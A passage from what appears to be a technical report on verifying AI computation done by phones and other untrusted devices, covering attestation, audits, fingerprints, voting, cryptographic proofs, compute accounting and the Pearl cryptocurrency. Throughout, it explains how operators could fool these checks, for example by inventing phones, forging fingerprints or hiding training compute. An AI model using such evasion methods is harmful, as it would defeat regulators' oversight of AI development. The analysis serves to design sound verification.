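Suppose an operator uses one leaked key to invent 50,000 phones and claims that each completed the 36,000-document job every night for ten nights before Google revokes the key. The false receipts would total 3.6 × 10^22 operations. Baskaran and colleagues specify that revocation in the Aegon receipt scheme is not retroactive, so receipts that the broker has already accepted remain valid. A compute scheme should not copy that rule, but cancelling every receipt signed under the leaked key would also erase genuine work by honest phones in the same batch.

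The verifier can limit the damage by counting how many phones use each key. Android has more than three billion devices, so a network of one million phones includes about one in 3,000 of them. If those phones are a random sample, a batch of 100,000 phones sharing a key should contribute about 33, and 50,000 phones on one key would be easy to spot. To spread those 50,000 across keys at about 33 each, the operator would need about 1,500 leaked keys. The test is weaker if the network recruits in one country or uses mostly one phone model, because honest phones would then cluster in a few batches.

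Certifying keys over the internet limits leaks in a different way. In the process described in *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022), each phone generates a permanent key pair, and the factory records only the public half. When the phone first goes online, it creates a supply of attestation keys and sends Google a request signed with its permanent key. Google checks the request against the factory's records and returns certificates for the new keys. Bires put the certificates' lifetime at up to two months, but Google says phones now replace them every 14 days.

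A stolen attestation key of this kind is useful for two weeks at most, and blocking it affects one phone instead of 100,000. Google can also refuse new certificates to a phone running software with a known flaw, and resume issuing them once the owner installs the fix.

These limits depend on Google discovering the problem. If someone extracts a phone's permanent key, they can keep requesting certificates until Google refuses. Google may be slow to notice, because its server keeps no lasting record of what it signs for each phone. The verifier can't count phones per key either, since every app on a phone gets a different key and the keys keep changing. This privacy protection stops companies from tracking a phone, but it also makes it harder to detect one phone posing as many.

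Many phones will keep their factory keys for years. A phone that launched with an older version of Android may still have a factory key after updating to Android 16, so we can't tell from Android 16's 25.4% share how many phones have switched from factory keys.

### Attestation on very small processors

Researchers have spent two decades trying to get reliable evidence from devices with little or no security hardware. Most of this work concerns microcontrollers.

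The cheapest approach relies on timing and needs no added hardware. In SWATT, which Seshadri and others published in 2004, the verifier sends a random challenge, and the device computes a checksum over its memory, reading it in an order that depends on the challenge. Altered code changes the result. An attacker can keep a clean copy of the original code and redirect the checksum to it, but the extra instructions slow the calculation, by about 13% in SWATT, so the verifier rejects late answers.

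A timely answer shows that the device's memory held the expected contents at that moment, but only if the verifier knows exactly how fast the device is, nobody can write a faster checksum, and no other machine can help. In 2009, Castelluccia and others demonstrated attacks on several schemes of this kind. A phone at home would break these conditions even without such attacks, because heat can slow an unmodified phone by far more than 13%, and a dishonest owner can pass the challenge to a gaming PC.

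Hybrid designs add a small amount of trusted hardware. SMART, which El Defrawy and others published in 2012, adds read-only memory that holds a secret key and a short attestation program, and a circuit that lets the processor read the key only while it is running that program. The program has to run from its first instruction to its last. Malware elsewhere on the device therefore can't read the key or jump into the middle of the program. The program combines the key, the verifier's challenge and the contents of memory into a value that the verifier can check.

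VRASED (2019) uses a similar design and proves mathematically that the hardware and software together meet a precise definition of security. The design adds only a few per cent to the processor's logic. Checking 4 kilobytes of memory takes roughly half a second at 8 MHz, and the device can do nothing else while the check runs. At that rate, checking a one-gigabyte AI model would take more than a day, though a phone's processor could hash the same file in seconds.

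SMART and VRASED both show what was in memory, but not whether the device ran it. APEX (2020), from the same research group as VRASED, provides a *proof of execution*. Its hardware keeps a one-bit flag that stays set only if the chosen code ran from start to finish without interruption and nothing has since altered the code or its output. The device then attests the code, the output and the flag together. APEX and VRASED together add roughly 15% to the original processor's logic. The code runs at its normal speed, and the attestation adds its usual delay afterwards. This proof is close to what a compute receipt needs, because it ties an output to the program and device that produced it.

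Unmodified code can also misbehave if an attacker makes its parts run in the wrong order. *Control-flow attestation* is meant to detect this by comparing the path the program took, such as the one ARA logs, with the permitted paths. C-FLAT (Abera and others, 2016) did this with the TrustZone hardware already in many Arm processors. It takes longer for programs with more branches because the device has to record each one.

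### Why these methods don't reach a phone's NPU

A simple microcontroller runs one instruction at a time, so a small circuit can monitor all the relevant activity. But a phone has several processor cores and an operating system that constantly switches between tasks. Applying APEX's rule against interruptions to the overnight sorting job would make at least part of the phone unusable for half an hour.

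A phone's neural processing unit (NPU) is separate from its main processor. The main processor gives the NPU a list of commands, and the NPU then fetches the weights and inputs from memory and feeds them to thousands of multiplying circuits. A proof of execution on the main processor would show that it issued the commands, but not that the NPU carried them out. Proving that would require a meter inside the NPU, which nobody could add to phones already in use.

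Control-flow attestation would reveal little even if it covered the NPU. A conventional neural network performs the same operations in the same order for inputs of the same size, whatever its weights are. Two models with the same structure would therefore produce identical control-flow paths, even if one sorted documents and the other did something forbidden. The verifier would need a hash of the weights that the NPU actually read, which control-flow attestation doesn't provide.

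### A million phones, of which 300,000 cannot attest

Suppose a project enrols one million phones and the regulator accepts attestations from 700,000 of them. The other 300,000 lack the necessary hardware or run software that is too old. If the fleet averages 5 TOPS per phone but these 300,000 average only 1, because most are old or cheap, they provide 6% of the computing power despite being 30% of the phones.

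If 1% of the owners of the 300,000 phones would cheat, rejecting all of those phones would exclude 3,000 cheats and 297,000 honest people. The rejections would fall mostly on people with cheap phones. In the 2024 data, phones with the least memory were about ten times as likely to lack a TEE as those in the middle group. Some of the 700,000 would also fail through no fault of their owners. Moghimi and colleagues found that about 0.1% of attempts to create a common type of key ended in an error. At that rate, about 700 phones would fail each time the project asked for new keys. Errors were more frequent on phones with faulty software, so trying again would not always help.

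Accepting the 300,000 on equal terms would change who cheats. The 1% figure depends on owners behaving the same way whatever the rule is, but a dishonest owner of a new phone could claim that it was an old one. An operator could also invent phones, running AI jobs on data-centre chips and reporting the work as coming from old phones in people's homes. If the regulator credited each phone with up to 40 TOPS around the clock, 300,000 invented phones could disguise the output of about 6,060 H100s.

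The regulator could instead cap the credit at what an old phone can plausibly do. If each phone were credited with 30% of 1 TOPS for eight hours a day, 300,000 phones could account for the work of only about 15 H100s. An honest owner would lose very little credit, because an old phone could hardly do more.

| Policy for the 300,000 | Honest owners excluded | Computing power lost | H100s that invented phones could disguise |
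|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 297,000 | 6% | None by this route |
| Accept on equal terms | None | None | About 6,060 |
| Accept with capped credit | None | Almost none | About 15 |

The cap works only if the regulator also limits the number of unattested phones, since an operator can easily invent more. The regulator could require a separate phone number for each one, or let an operator enrol no more than three unattested phones for every seven that attest. Both rules would be a nuisance for honest projects in poorer countries, where old phones are more common.

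The regulator can also have a larger share of the unattested work redone. If it rechecks 1% of the work from attesting phones and 10% of the rest, it rechecks about 1.5% of all the work, compared with 1% if it used the lower rate for every phone. The extra checking adds little computation because the weaker phones do only a small share of the work.

For most purposes, capping these devices' credit and rechecking more of their work seems better than excluding them. Confidential jobs are an exception, because checking the results later cannot undo a leak of private documents or secret model weights. It is reasonable to send such jobs only to phones that can attest.

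## Checking the returned work instead of the device

A regulator that reruns part of the work returned by old phones is using a *result check*, which tests whether an output is correct regardless of the device that produced it. Result checks need no key inside the phone and no help from its maker, so they work as well on a gaming PC or a ten-year-old laptop as on the newest phone. The least demanding checks add less than 1% to a job's computation, and the most demanding multiply it by fifty or more.

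### Random audits and deposits

The simplest check is to redo a random part of the job. Rechecking 299 results gives a 95% chance of catching a prover who falsifies 1% of the results, by the formula for spot checks given earlier. For a phone that sorts 36,000 documents overnight, that is 0.8% of the work.

The phone has to return all its labels, or a hash of them, before the verifier picks the sample. Otherwise the owner could label the 299 sampled documents properly and guess the rest. The verifier can also include documents whose labels it already knows, and can reuse them on many phones until owners start comparing the documents they receive.

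If 1% of all labels from a network of a million phones were false, 299 checks in total would probably find at least one, but each false label found would implicate only one phone. To catch any given phone that falsifies 1% of its labels with the same confidence, the verifier needs to make 299 checks on that phone. This is still only 0.8% of the work if each phone sorts 36,000 documents. If each sorts only 1,000 a night, the verifier has to recheck about 26% of them to reach that confidence in one night, so it should spread the checks over several weeks.

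*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes audits of this kind in Prime Intellect's training run, where untrusted machines generated much of the text. Validators reward valid batches and penalise invalid ones. They can save effort by checking only a random sample, because contributors don't know which batches will be checked.

A penalty requires the cheat to have something to lose, such as a deposit. Suppose faking one piece of work saves an owner an amount *g*, the verifier audits a fraction *q* of the pieces, and a cheat who fails an audit loses both the saving and the deposit *D*. Cheating then loses money on average if

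*D* > *g* × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

At an audit rate of 1%, the deposit must exceed 99 times the saving. If faking a whole night's work saves one cent of electricity, the owner has to deposit about a dollar. The verifier can reduce the deposit by auditing individual documents instead of whole nights. Faking one document saves 1/36,000 of a cent, so a deposit of three thousandths of a cent would be enough. Faking more documents doesn't help the owner, because the expected penalty grows faster than the saving.

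A deposit deters people who cheat to save money. It would hardly deter an operator who falsifies results to hide a secret training run, since the run could be worth far more than any deposit an ordinary phone owner could afford. It would also punish an honest owner whose phone produced a slightly different result than the verifier's computer did, which happens surprisingly often.

### Why honest chips disagree

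A chip stores a floating-point number with a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so two chips that both work correctly can get different totals if they add the same numbers in different orders. Suppose two chips keep three significant digits and have to add 1,000, 4 and 4. The first chip works from the left. It gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. The second chip adds the two fours first and gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

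An AI model adds up thousands of products for nearly every number it calculates, and different chips divide these additions among their circuits differently, so their results can differ. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that Nvidia leaves details of its matrix circuits unspecified, including how they round and how they treat extremely small numbers. *EigenAI* (2026) traces further differences to mathematical libraries and to the software that runs the model. Even a single chip's results can vary, because the order of additions may depend on how many requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that ran the same prompt 1,000 times through the same software, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different outputs.

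Most of these errors are tiny, but a language model picks each token by comparing scores. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and all the later text depends on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched when the verifier used the same random numbers as the provider and predicted each token from the provider's preceding text. At a 98% match rate, a 100-token reply would have a 13% chance of matching throughout. If labels differed as often as tokens, an audit of 299 documents would count about six labels as wrong even if the phone were honest.

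One remedy is to copy the prover's setup exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports exact predictions of outputs from four types of Nvidia data-centre chip. The verifier has to know the hardware, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together. With phones, a verifier would need one of every phone model in the network. BOINC, the software behind many volunteer computing projects, has a similar option that sends copies of a task only to computers that should round numbers the same way.

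Another remedy is to fix the order of the additions. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with a library called RepOps. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum, so a chip can still work on many entries at once while adding the products within each entry in the prescribed order. Running a model of one billion weights with RepOps took 58% longer on an A100 and 218% longer on a T4, an older and smaller card.

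RepOps works in 32-bit arithmetic, because fewer chips follow a common standard at 16 bits. The reported overheads are relative to ordinary 32-bit software, so they leave out the slowdown from using 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic, which may be larger. An H100's ordinary 32-bit rate is only about a fifteenth of its 16-bit rate. The slowdown could be even greater on a phone, because makers design NPUs mainly for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

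Integers avoid the problem because they add up to the same total in any order. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) converted language models so that every step, including the rounding, uses integers. One converted model with 32 billion weights chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Two others scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Converting a model to integers therefore seems to change what it writes more than how well it performs. Conversion is probably the best remedy for phones, whose NPUs already work in 8-bit integers, but the project and the verifier must both use the converted model.

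### Checking a matrix product

Most of an AI model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, and a verifier can check a matrix product without repeating it. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published the method in the 1970s. The prover claims that *A* × *B* = *C*. The verifier picks a column of random numbers, *r*, and then:

1. multiplies *B* by *r*;
2. multiplies *A* by the result;
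3. multiplies *C* by *r*, and compares the two answers.

If *C* is correct, the answers match. Multiplying two *n*×*n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications by the ordinary method, while the test takes 3*n*². For 4,096×4,096 matrices, the test needs about 1/1,400 as many multiplications.

Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover returns 51 instead of 50. With *r* = (1, 1), steps 1 and 2 give (41, 93) and step 3 gives (41, 94), which exposes the error. With *r* = (1, 0), both answers are (19, 43), because the zero cancels the column containing the error. If each entry of *r* is 0 or 1 at random, a wrong product passes at most half the time. Twenty independent tests reduce the chance of passing to less than one in a million and require only 1.5% as much computation as the multiplication.

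The test is exact for integers. With floating-point numbers, the verifier has to allow a margin for rounding, and a cheat could hide small errors within it.

For a language model on a phone, the larger problem is that the verifier needs the matrix products, which a label or a reply doesn't contain. A typical model with one billion weights produces roughly 380,000 numbers per token in these products. At four bytes each, a 1,000-token document produces 1.5 gigabytes, which would take over three minutes to upload on a home connection of 60 megabits a second. The verifier could rerun the model on the whole document in a twentieth of a second on a processor doing 40 trillion operations a second. Freivalds' test is therefore more useful between machines in the same building, or for a job whose answer is a large matrix.

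### Fingerprints of a model's calculations

Instead of sending all its intermediate results, a device can send a small sample of them. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, designed a fingerprint that tolerates rounding:

1. Once every 32 tokens, the device takes the output of the model's last layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
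2. It keeps the 128 largest values and their positions, because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones, and packs them into 258 bytes.
3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished text through its own copy of the model and recalculates the same values.
4. It rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 values have a different exponent, which gives a number's rough size, or if the remaining digits differ too much.

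Verifying the text is much faster than generating it, because the model only has to read the finished text. *INTELLECT-2* reports a speedup of up to 100 times.

Ong and colleagues compared A100s with RTX 4090 gaming cards but didn't test phones. Honest runs differed in at most 20 of the 128 exponents, and changing the software for one part of the model raised the maximum to 28. Altering the prompt changed at least 67, and using another model changed at least 125, so the limit of 38 separated honest from dishonest runs without error. Smaller changes are harder to detect. The gap between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic was narrow, and Ong and colleagues expect slight retraining to be difficult to spot.

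A fingerprint shows that a text is consistent with a model, not that the model wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues note that a provider could write any text, run the declared model over it once, and submit a perfect fingerprint. This would save almost no work on the document-sorting job, which consists almost entirely of reading the documents. It could save a lot of work on writing jobs, because a phone writes far more slowly than it reads. The phone's owner could have a small model write the text and use the declared model only to produce the fingerprints.

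Karvonen and colleagues close this gap with Token-DiFR, which checks the tokens the device chose and requires it to send only the text. Language models usually add random numbers to the tokens' scores before choosing one, so that their replies vary. If the verifier knows the seed from which the device generated those numbers, it can predict nearly every token. Where the device chose a different token, the verifier measures how far that token's score falls below the predicted token's. Rounding produces a few small differences in score, while a different model produces more and larger ones.

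In tests on three models, Token-DiFR needed about 300 tokens to distinguish almost perfectly between honest runs and runs with weights compressed to 4 bits. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler shortcut, which stored the conversation so far in 8 bits. A version that compares internal values, as TOPLOC does, detected the 4-bit weights with two tokens.

When the honest runs of one model came from both A100s and H200s, the simplest version of Token-DiFR could no longer detect a slight increase in the randomness of the output. Giving more weight to rare, large differences restored its accuracy. Phones probably differ from each other more than two Nvidia data-centre chips do, so a verifier would have to tolerate larger differences and would miss more kinds of cheating.

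False alarms also matter more in a large network. Karvonen and colleagues set their tests to flag 1% of honest batches. If 1% of a million phones cheat and such a test catches all of them, it flags 10,000 cheating phones and 9,900 honest ones. A second test on new text would clear nearly all the honest phones if the false alarms were random. But a phone with an unusual chip may fail every time, so the verifier should test each model of phone before it accuses an owner.

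### Voting

A verifier that can't run the model itself can give the same task to several devices and accept the majority answer. BOINC has long used replication of this kind. If a fraction *p* of the devices collude to return the same wrong answer, a majority of three is wrong with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

For *p* = 10%, the error rate with three copies is 2.8%. Five copies reduce it to 0.9%. Sending out two copies, and a third only when they disagree, gives the same 2.8% error rate with an average of 2.18 copies.

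Voting more than doubles the work, while an audit of 299 documents adds 0.8%. But with voting, the verifier doesn't need a powerful computer, and the vote usually provides the correct answer as well as revealing the wrong one. Answers from honest devices must be counted as matching, so voting needs exact arithmetic or a rule for deciding when two answers are close enough.

Voting also depends on the devices belonging to different people. If an operator creates enough fake phones to make up 30% of a network, a majority vote among three randomly chosen phones is wrong 21.6% of the time. An operator that also assigns the tasks can win every vote by sending all three copies to phones it controls. A regulator that relies on voting should therefore choose the devices itself, at random, from a list that limits fake phones.

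### Settling a dispute with one honest device

*Refereed delegation*, which Canetti and others proposed, gives the right answer if at least one device is honest. Two devices do the same job, and each records a hash of its progress after every step. If their final answers differ, a referee asks each for its hash from the halfway point. If the hashes match, the devices diverged in the second half; otherwise, they diverged in the first. The referee keeps halving the range until one step remains. Finding that step among a million takes about 20 rounds, because 2^20 is slightly over a million. The referee then performs the step itself to see which device got it wrong.

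Arun and colleagues adapted this method to AI. Their referee requests a batch of hashes in each round instead of just one, so it could narrow a million steps to one in three rounds by requesting 100 at a time. A single training step is still a lot of work, so the devices also hash the inputs and outputs of every operation within it. The referee finds the first operation on which the devices disagree and reruns only that, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

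If 10% of devices collude, both devices in a pair are dishonest 1% of the time, and all three in a trio are dishonest 0.1% of the time. At least two of the three are dishonest 2.8% of the time, which is enough to corrupt a majority vote. The extra security over a majority vote depends on honest devices getting identical results, so Arun and colleagues use RepOps. With two devices and RepOps' overhead on the A100, running the billion-weight model takes 3.2 times as much computation as an ordinary run.

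Training adds a storage problem. A device that keeps 20 snapshots has to repeat less than 6% of the run during a dispute, but 20 snapshots of a model with eight billion weights take up several hundred gigabytes. Even with one billion weights, the snapshots would take up about 80 gigabytes, which few phone owners could spare.

Refereed delegation adds little to the overnight sorting job. Each document is a separate task, so the referee can settle any dispute by rerunning the task for the one document in question. The method is worth its complexity when each step depends on the one before, as in training.

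### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check a computation without rerunning it or having the model. The prover expresses the whole calculation as equations, commits to every intermediate value with hashes, and then answers random challenges about those values. If even one equation is false, the prover will fail nearly all possible challenges, much as an incorrect matrix product fails Freivalds' test. A *zero-knowledge* proof also keeps the weights and other private data secret.

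Proofs have become much faster to produce, and some published estimates are misleading. Ong and colleagues calculated that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would need 23 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens. They multiplied 986 seconds by 2,000, but according to Solberg, the 986 seconds are needed only once for each model. After that, zkLLM can prove a text of 2,048 tokens in about 13 minutes.

The table gives Solberg's figures, except for zkLLM's memory, which comes from Ong and colleagues. FlashProve is a system from the AI company Anthropic.

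| System and model | Tokens proved | Hardware | Time | Memory (card + computer) | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 13 billion weights | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 23 GB + not given | Yes |
| FlashProve, 401 billion weights, 16 billion used per token | 24 texts of 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | Up to 80 GB + 260 GB | Yes |
| Sable, 32 billion weights | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 40 GB + 108 GB | No |
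| Sable, 30 billion weights, 3 billion used per token | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | 19 GB + 77 GB | No |

For the 32-billion-weight model, producing Sable's proof takes about 50 times as long as the computation it covers and costs 6.4 cents at rental prices. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. FlashProve covers a much larger model and keeps the weights secret, but each proof checks only one token by default. Sable checks the whole reply but leaks information about the weights. About 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

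Solberg's tests used a 96-gigabyte server card. On that card, Sable needs about 0.7 trillionths of a second per weight per token, so a 1,000-token document and a model with one billion weights would take 0.7 seconds. The card's memory is about 26 times as fast as that of the phone described earlier. If the phone were slower by the same factor, it would need roughly 18 seconds per document and more than a week for one night's 36,000 documents. Even this is probably optimistic, because the proof uses 31-bit arithmetic and an NPU's 8-bit circuits are poorly suited to it. Memory capacity might be less of an obstacle, because a small model and short documents need far less than the amounts in the table.

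The phone could instead prove only its work on the 299 documents in a random audit, which would take about an hour and a half. But a verifier with its own copy of the model could rerun those documents in 15 seconds on a 40-TOPS processor at its rated speed. A proof from a phone is worth producing only when the verifier isn't allowed to see the model or the documents, and then it has to be zero-knowledge.

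Gaming PCs are closer to being able to produce proofs. Song (2026) ran an early version of the *FlashProve-Next* prover on a PC with a 16-gigabyte gaming card, using a model with 0.6 billion weights. The prover, which is independent of Anthropic's system, saves work by proving only a random sample of the calculation. It also accepts ordinary floating-point arithmetic within set tolerances, so the model doesn't have to be converted to integers. A later version took 450 seconds for a model of the same size on an 84-gigabyte professional card.

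Because the check relies on sampling, a provider could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass at the default setting. Lowering this limit to a tenth would make the proof take about 6.6 times the resources. The work is a new preprint by a single researcher, and other teams will need to test its claims. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari found that none of the large AI providers surveyed offered zero-knowledge proofs of inference, and judged that such proofs needed roughly five to ten more years of development.

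### Proofs of training

Proving a training run is harder because the proof has to cover every update to the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) cites about 15 minutes of proving time per update for Kaizen, a system tested on a small image model. At that rate, a run with 100,000 updates would take almost three years to prove, and a language model would take far longer.

Some methods, such as Proof-of-Learning, require less computation. In Proof-of-Learning, the trainer saves snapshots of the weights, and the verifier reruns the parts of training where the weights changed most. Arun and colleagues report that other researchers have demonstrated practical attacks on these methods, and consider such methods suitable only for low-value work.

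Liang and colleagues have the trainer prove how well the finished model performs, without verifying the training run. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's error in predicting the next token. The auditor reveals the test texts only after the trainer commits to the weights, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit them. The trainer then returns a score with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced it. For texts of 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These figures are sums of separate measurements for the main operations, so a complete proof could take longer.

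The proof could help a regulator test what a secret model can do. It doesn't help enforce a limit on training compute, because it would be the same whether training took 10^22 or 10^26 FLOP.

### Which device did the work, and what else it did

Every check in this section would pass even if the device's owner had sent the documents to another machine. Song states that a FlashProve-Next proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which chip performed it. If a million phones each had 36,000 documents to sort, about 1,300 H100s running at their rated speed for eight hours could produce every label. Audits and votes would accept the labels because they would be correct, and the H100s could produce the fingerprints too.

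Rounding errors may help show where the work took place, since different chips leave different patterns in the last digits. But a cheat could imitate another chip's rounding in software, and *Hawkeye* aims to reproduce this kind of behaviour for Nvidia's chips. Attestation of a carefully reviewed app is better evidence, as long as nobody has tampered with the app or the operating system since they loaded.

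Correct results also can't show what a device did the rest of the time, such as during the seven and a half hours of the night when the sorting job isn't running.

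## Turning checked computations into a compute total

A regulator that limits the size of training runs has to consider the unexplained hours on all devices together. The usual proposal is *compute accounting*, in which the regulator adds up the declared work it has checked, subtracts that total from what the hardware could have done, and asks whether the remainder is big enough to hide a forbidden run. An honest operator hopes to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation, a conclusion described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

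Heim and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean a cloud company estimating each customer's compute use from the number of chips rented and for how long. That estimate is an upper limit on the compute used by any single job the customer ran, even if the company can't tell what the job was. Nobody bills phone owners by the hour, so phones have no such record.

### Adding up receipts

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each data-centre chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". This processor monitors everything that enters and leaves the chip and signs a receipt for each result. The receipt travels with the result to the next chip. Ansari notes that the design is still at an early stage.

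No phone has a guarantee processor. A phone's receipts would have to come from a reviewed app, which is weaker evidence, but they could hold much the same information. For the overnight job, a receipt would contain:

- the phone's certified key and the verifier's challenge for that night;
- the start and end times;
- hashes of the model's weights, the documents and the labels;
- the number of operations and their precision, here 7.2 × 10^16 at 8 bits;
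- the numbers of any earlier receipts whose results the job used.

The last entry is empty for the sorting job but essential in training because every update builds on earlier ones. If three phones contribute *X*, *Y* and *Z* FLOP to one set of weights, a further receipt can certify that the weights took *X* + *Y* + *Z* FLOP to produce. Petrie and colleagues would let the hardware report only that the total is below some limit, so that the regulator learns nothing else about the run.

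Running totals overcount once machines share results. If ten machines each do one unit of work per round and then average their weights, the first average represents 10 units. Each machine starts the second round from that average, adds one unit, and reports 11. The ten reports add up to 110, though the machines have done only 20 units. After three rounds the sum is 1,110 and the true figure is 30. Petrie and colleagues therefore want receipts to track where each operation came from. One way is to number every receipt, list all the distinct receipts behind the final weights, and add up the work on that list instead of the running totals.

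Counting work twice within a training run overstates the run's size and at worst causes a false alarm. Counting an innocent job twice is more dangerous, because it makes the unexplained compute look smaller than it is, which could conceal a real training run. The regulator can reject repeated receipt numbers and check that each phone's receipts for any period add up to no more than the phone could have done in that time. Work that phones repeat on purpose, for a majority vote, needs separate entries for the capacity used and the work contributed to the result. Three phones that each run a job of size *W* use 3*W* of capacity but contribute only *W* to the result.

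Even when receipts are accurate, an operator could hide some computation. During training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later, and Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could exploit this. Training normally takes about six operations per weight per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass, and repeating the forward pass raises the total to about eight. An operator that declares the repetition but has enough memory to skip it can use a quarter of the declared operations for something else and still produce the same model.

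A phone generating text may use only 0.35% of its rated arithmetic capacity, so counting operations leaves nearly all of that capacity unexplained even though the phone's memory is fully busy. Counting hours instead would account for all the time the phone was busy, but an operator could then claim an hour for a job that took ten minutes. To prevent that, the regulator has to know how long each job should take on each model of phone.

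With those corrections made, the argument is a subtraction:

unexplained compute = capacity of the listed devices − compute in checked receipts

If the result is below the limit, and no receipt belongs to a run above the limit, the listed devices can't have done a forbidden run unless it combined hidden work with declared work. The argument fails if the receipts describe the work incorrectly or if too many hours have no receipt.

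### Pearl: real multiplications under the wrong label

The cryptocurrency Pearl shows how much a computation's label can differ from the work done. Bitcoin and similar currencies reward computers, called miners, for *proof of work*. A miner feeds one input after another into a hash function until the output falls below a target. Finding such an input takes an enormous number of attempts, checking it takes one, and the hashes have no other use. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) proposes replacing most of this hashing with matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models. A company could then run its model and mine coins with the same multiplications. According to Hashrate Index, a site about mining, Weinstein is also chief executive of Pearl Research Labs, which is developing the currency.

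The protocol works as follows:

1. The miner chooses two matrices, *A* and *B*, and commits to them with a hash.
2. The miner derives two matrices of random-looking noise from that hash and adds one to *A* and the other to *B*.
3. The miner multiplies the noisy matrices block by block and hashes the intermediate results.
4. If a hash falls below the target, the miner submits a proof and earns coins.
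5. The miner removes the effect of the noise to recover *A* × *B*.

The noise stops a miner from skipping arithmetic by choosing matrices full of zeros, provided that a mathematical conjecture about the noise holds. The noise also has a simple structure, measured by its rank *r*, so removing it takes only about 4*n*²*r* multiplications, compared with *n*³ for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns and noise of rank 128, removing the noise adds about 3% to the multiplications.

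A Pearl proof shows that somebody did roughly the full amount of multiplication, whereas Freivalds' test shows only that the product is correct. The number of proofs also gives an estimate of a miner's total work, because every attempt has the same small chance of success. The relative error is about 1/√*k* after *k* proofs, so 10,000 proofs measure the work to within about 1%. However, the proofs don't show what the matrices were for, which makes them less useful for compute accounting.

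Komargodski and colleagues' definition of useful work requires that somebody would pay for the result. But the miner can choose any matrices, and the protocol has no way to test whether the result meets this requirement. Komargodski and colleagues don't claim that it does.

Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, investigated what miners did with that freedom. The network ran at 24 EH/s (24 quintillion hashes a second), which Basu equates to about 320,000 RTX 3090 gaming cards drawing an estimated 112 megawatts, or 350 watts each. Basu classes an H100 as mining at 500 to 700 trillion hashes a second, so the network mined as fast as 34,000 to 48,000 H100s would. Basu concludes that the network produced no useful AI computation.

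Part of the evidence comes from a mining program Basu wrote that used random numbers and contained no AI model. The network accepted 44 of its proofs, 3 from an RTX 3090 and 41 from an AMD data-centre chip. The most widely used mining program seems to work the same way. Its text strings include 4,803 related to matrix mining and none related to the common software for running AI models. While mining, it used at most 3.7 gigabytes of a card's memory, and Basu estimates that inference with matrices of the same size would need 16 to 40 gigabytes.

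Basu also examined 8,012 workers (machines connected to a mining pool) in a pool that accounts for about 21% of the network. About 96% of them had speeds typical of gaming cards, though some of these may have been A100s. All of them could have run inference, so their hardware did not prevent it.

The accepted proofs establish that Pearl pays for useless work, but the evidence that nobody did any useful work is weaker. Basu acknowledges that a text search can miss hidden code. The 8,012 workers also belong to one pool, and their speeds indicate what hardware they had but not what they multiplied.

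Miners had a financial reason to mine without running AI models. The latest version of the paper values a coin at $0.76. At that price, an RTX 3060 Ti earned 67% more than it cost to rent, an RTX 4090 earned 22% more, and an RTX 3090 earned 1% less. Some passages still give the RTX 3090 a loss of 72%, which corresponds to a coin price of $0.21. Basu estimates that running a language model alongside would slow mining by 10% to 30%. An RTX 3090 would then lose between 11% and 31% of its rent, unless its owner found a customer who would pay 2 to 6 cents an hour for the inference.

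The miners competed with people who did have a use for the cards. On the rental marketplace vast.ai, the price of budget cards rose by 38% after the mining program came out, and the share in use rose from 57% to 94%. The price of data-centre chips rose by about 15% over the same period, so Basu attributes only the remaining 23 percentage points of the increase in budget card prices to Pearl.

Pearl's developers say the network makes useful work possible, and their white paper describes a planned market in which customers would submit their own matrices. Together AI, a cloud company that has endorsed Pearl, already sells access to a version of Google's Gemma 4 31B model at a discount funded by mining revenue. Basu regards this as a financial subsidy, because Together AI runs the model on its own processors, separately from the 8,012 workers. But Basu's paper contains no measurements of the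 service. If Together AI mines with the same multiplications that answer its customers, as the protocol allows, then some of the network's work is useful and "zero" is too strong.

Pearl has since published a new specification with four checks on the miner's numbers. Ding (2026) explains in *On Pearl Blockchain's Proof of Useful Work* that the checks prevent miners from choosing matrices that make the multiplication easier. One check limits how many entries can be so large that the noise hardly affects them. None of the four checks verifies that the matrices come from an AI model.

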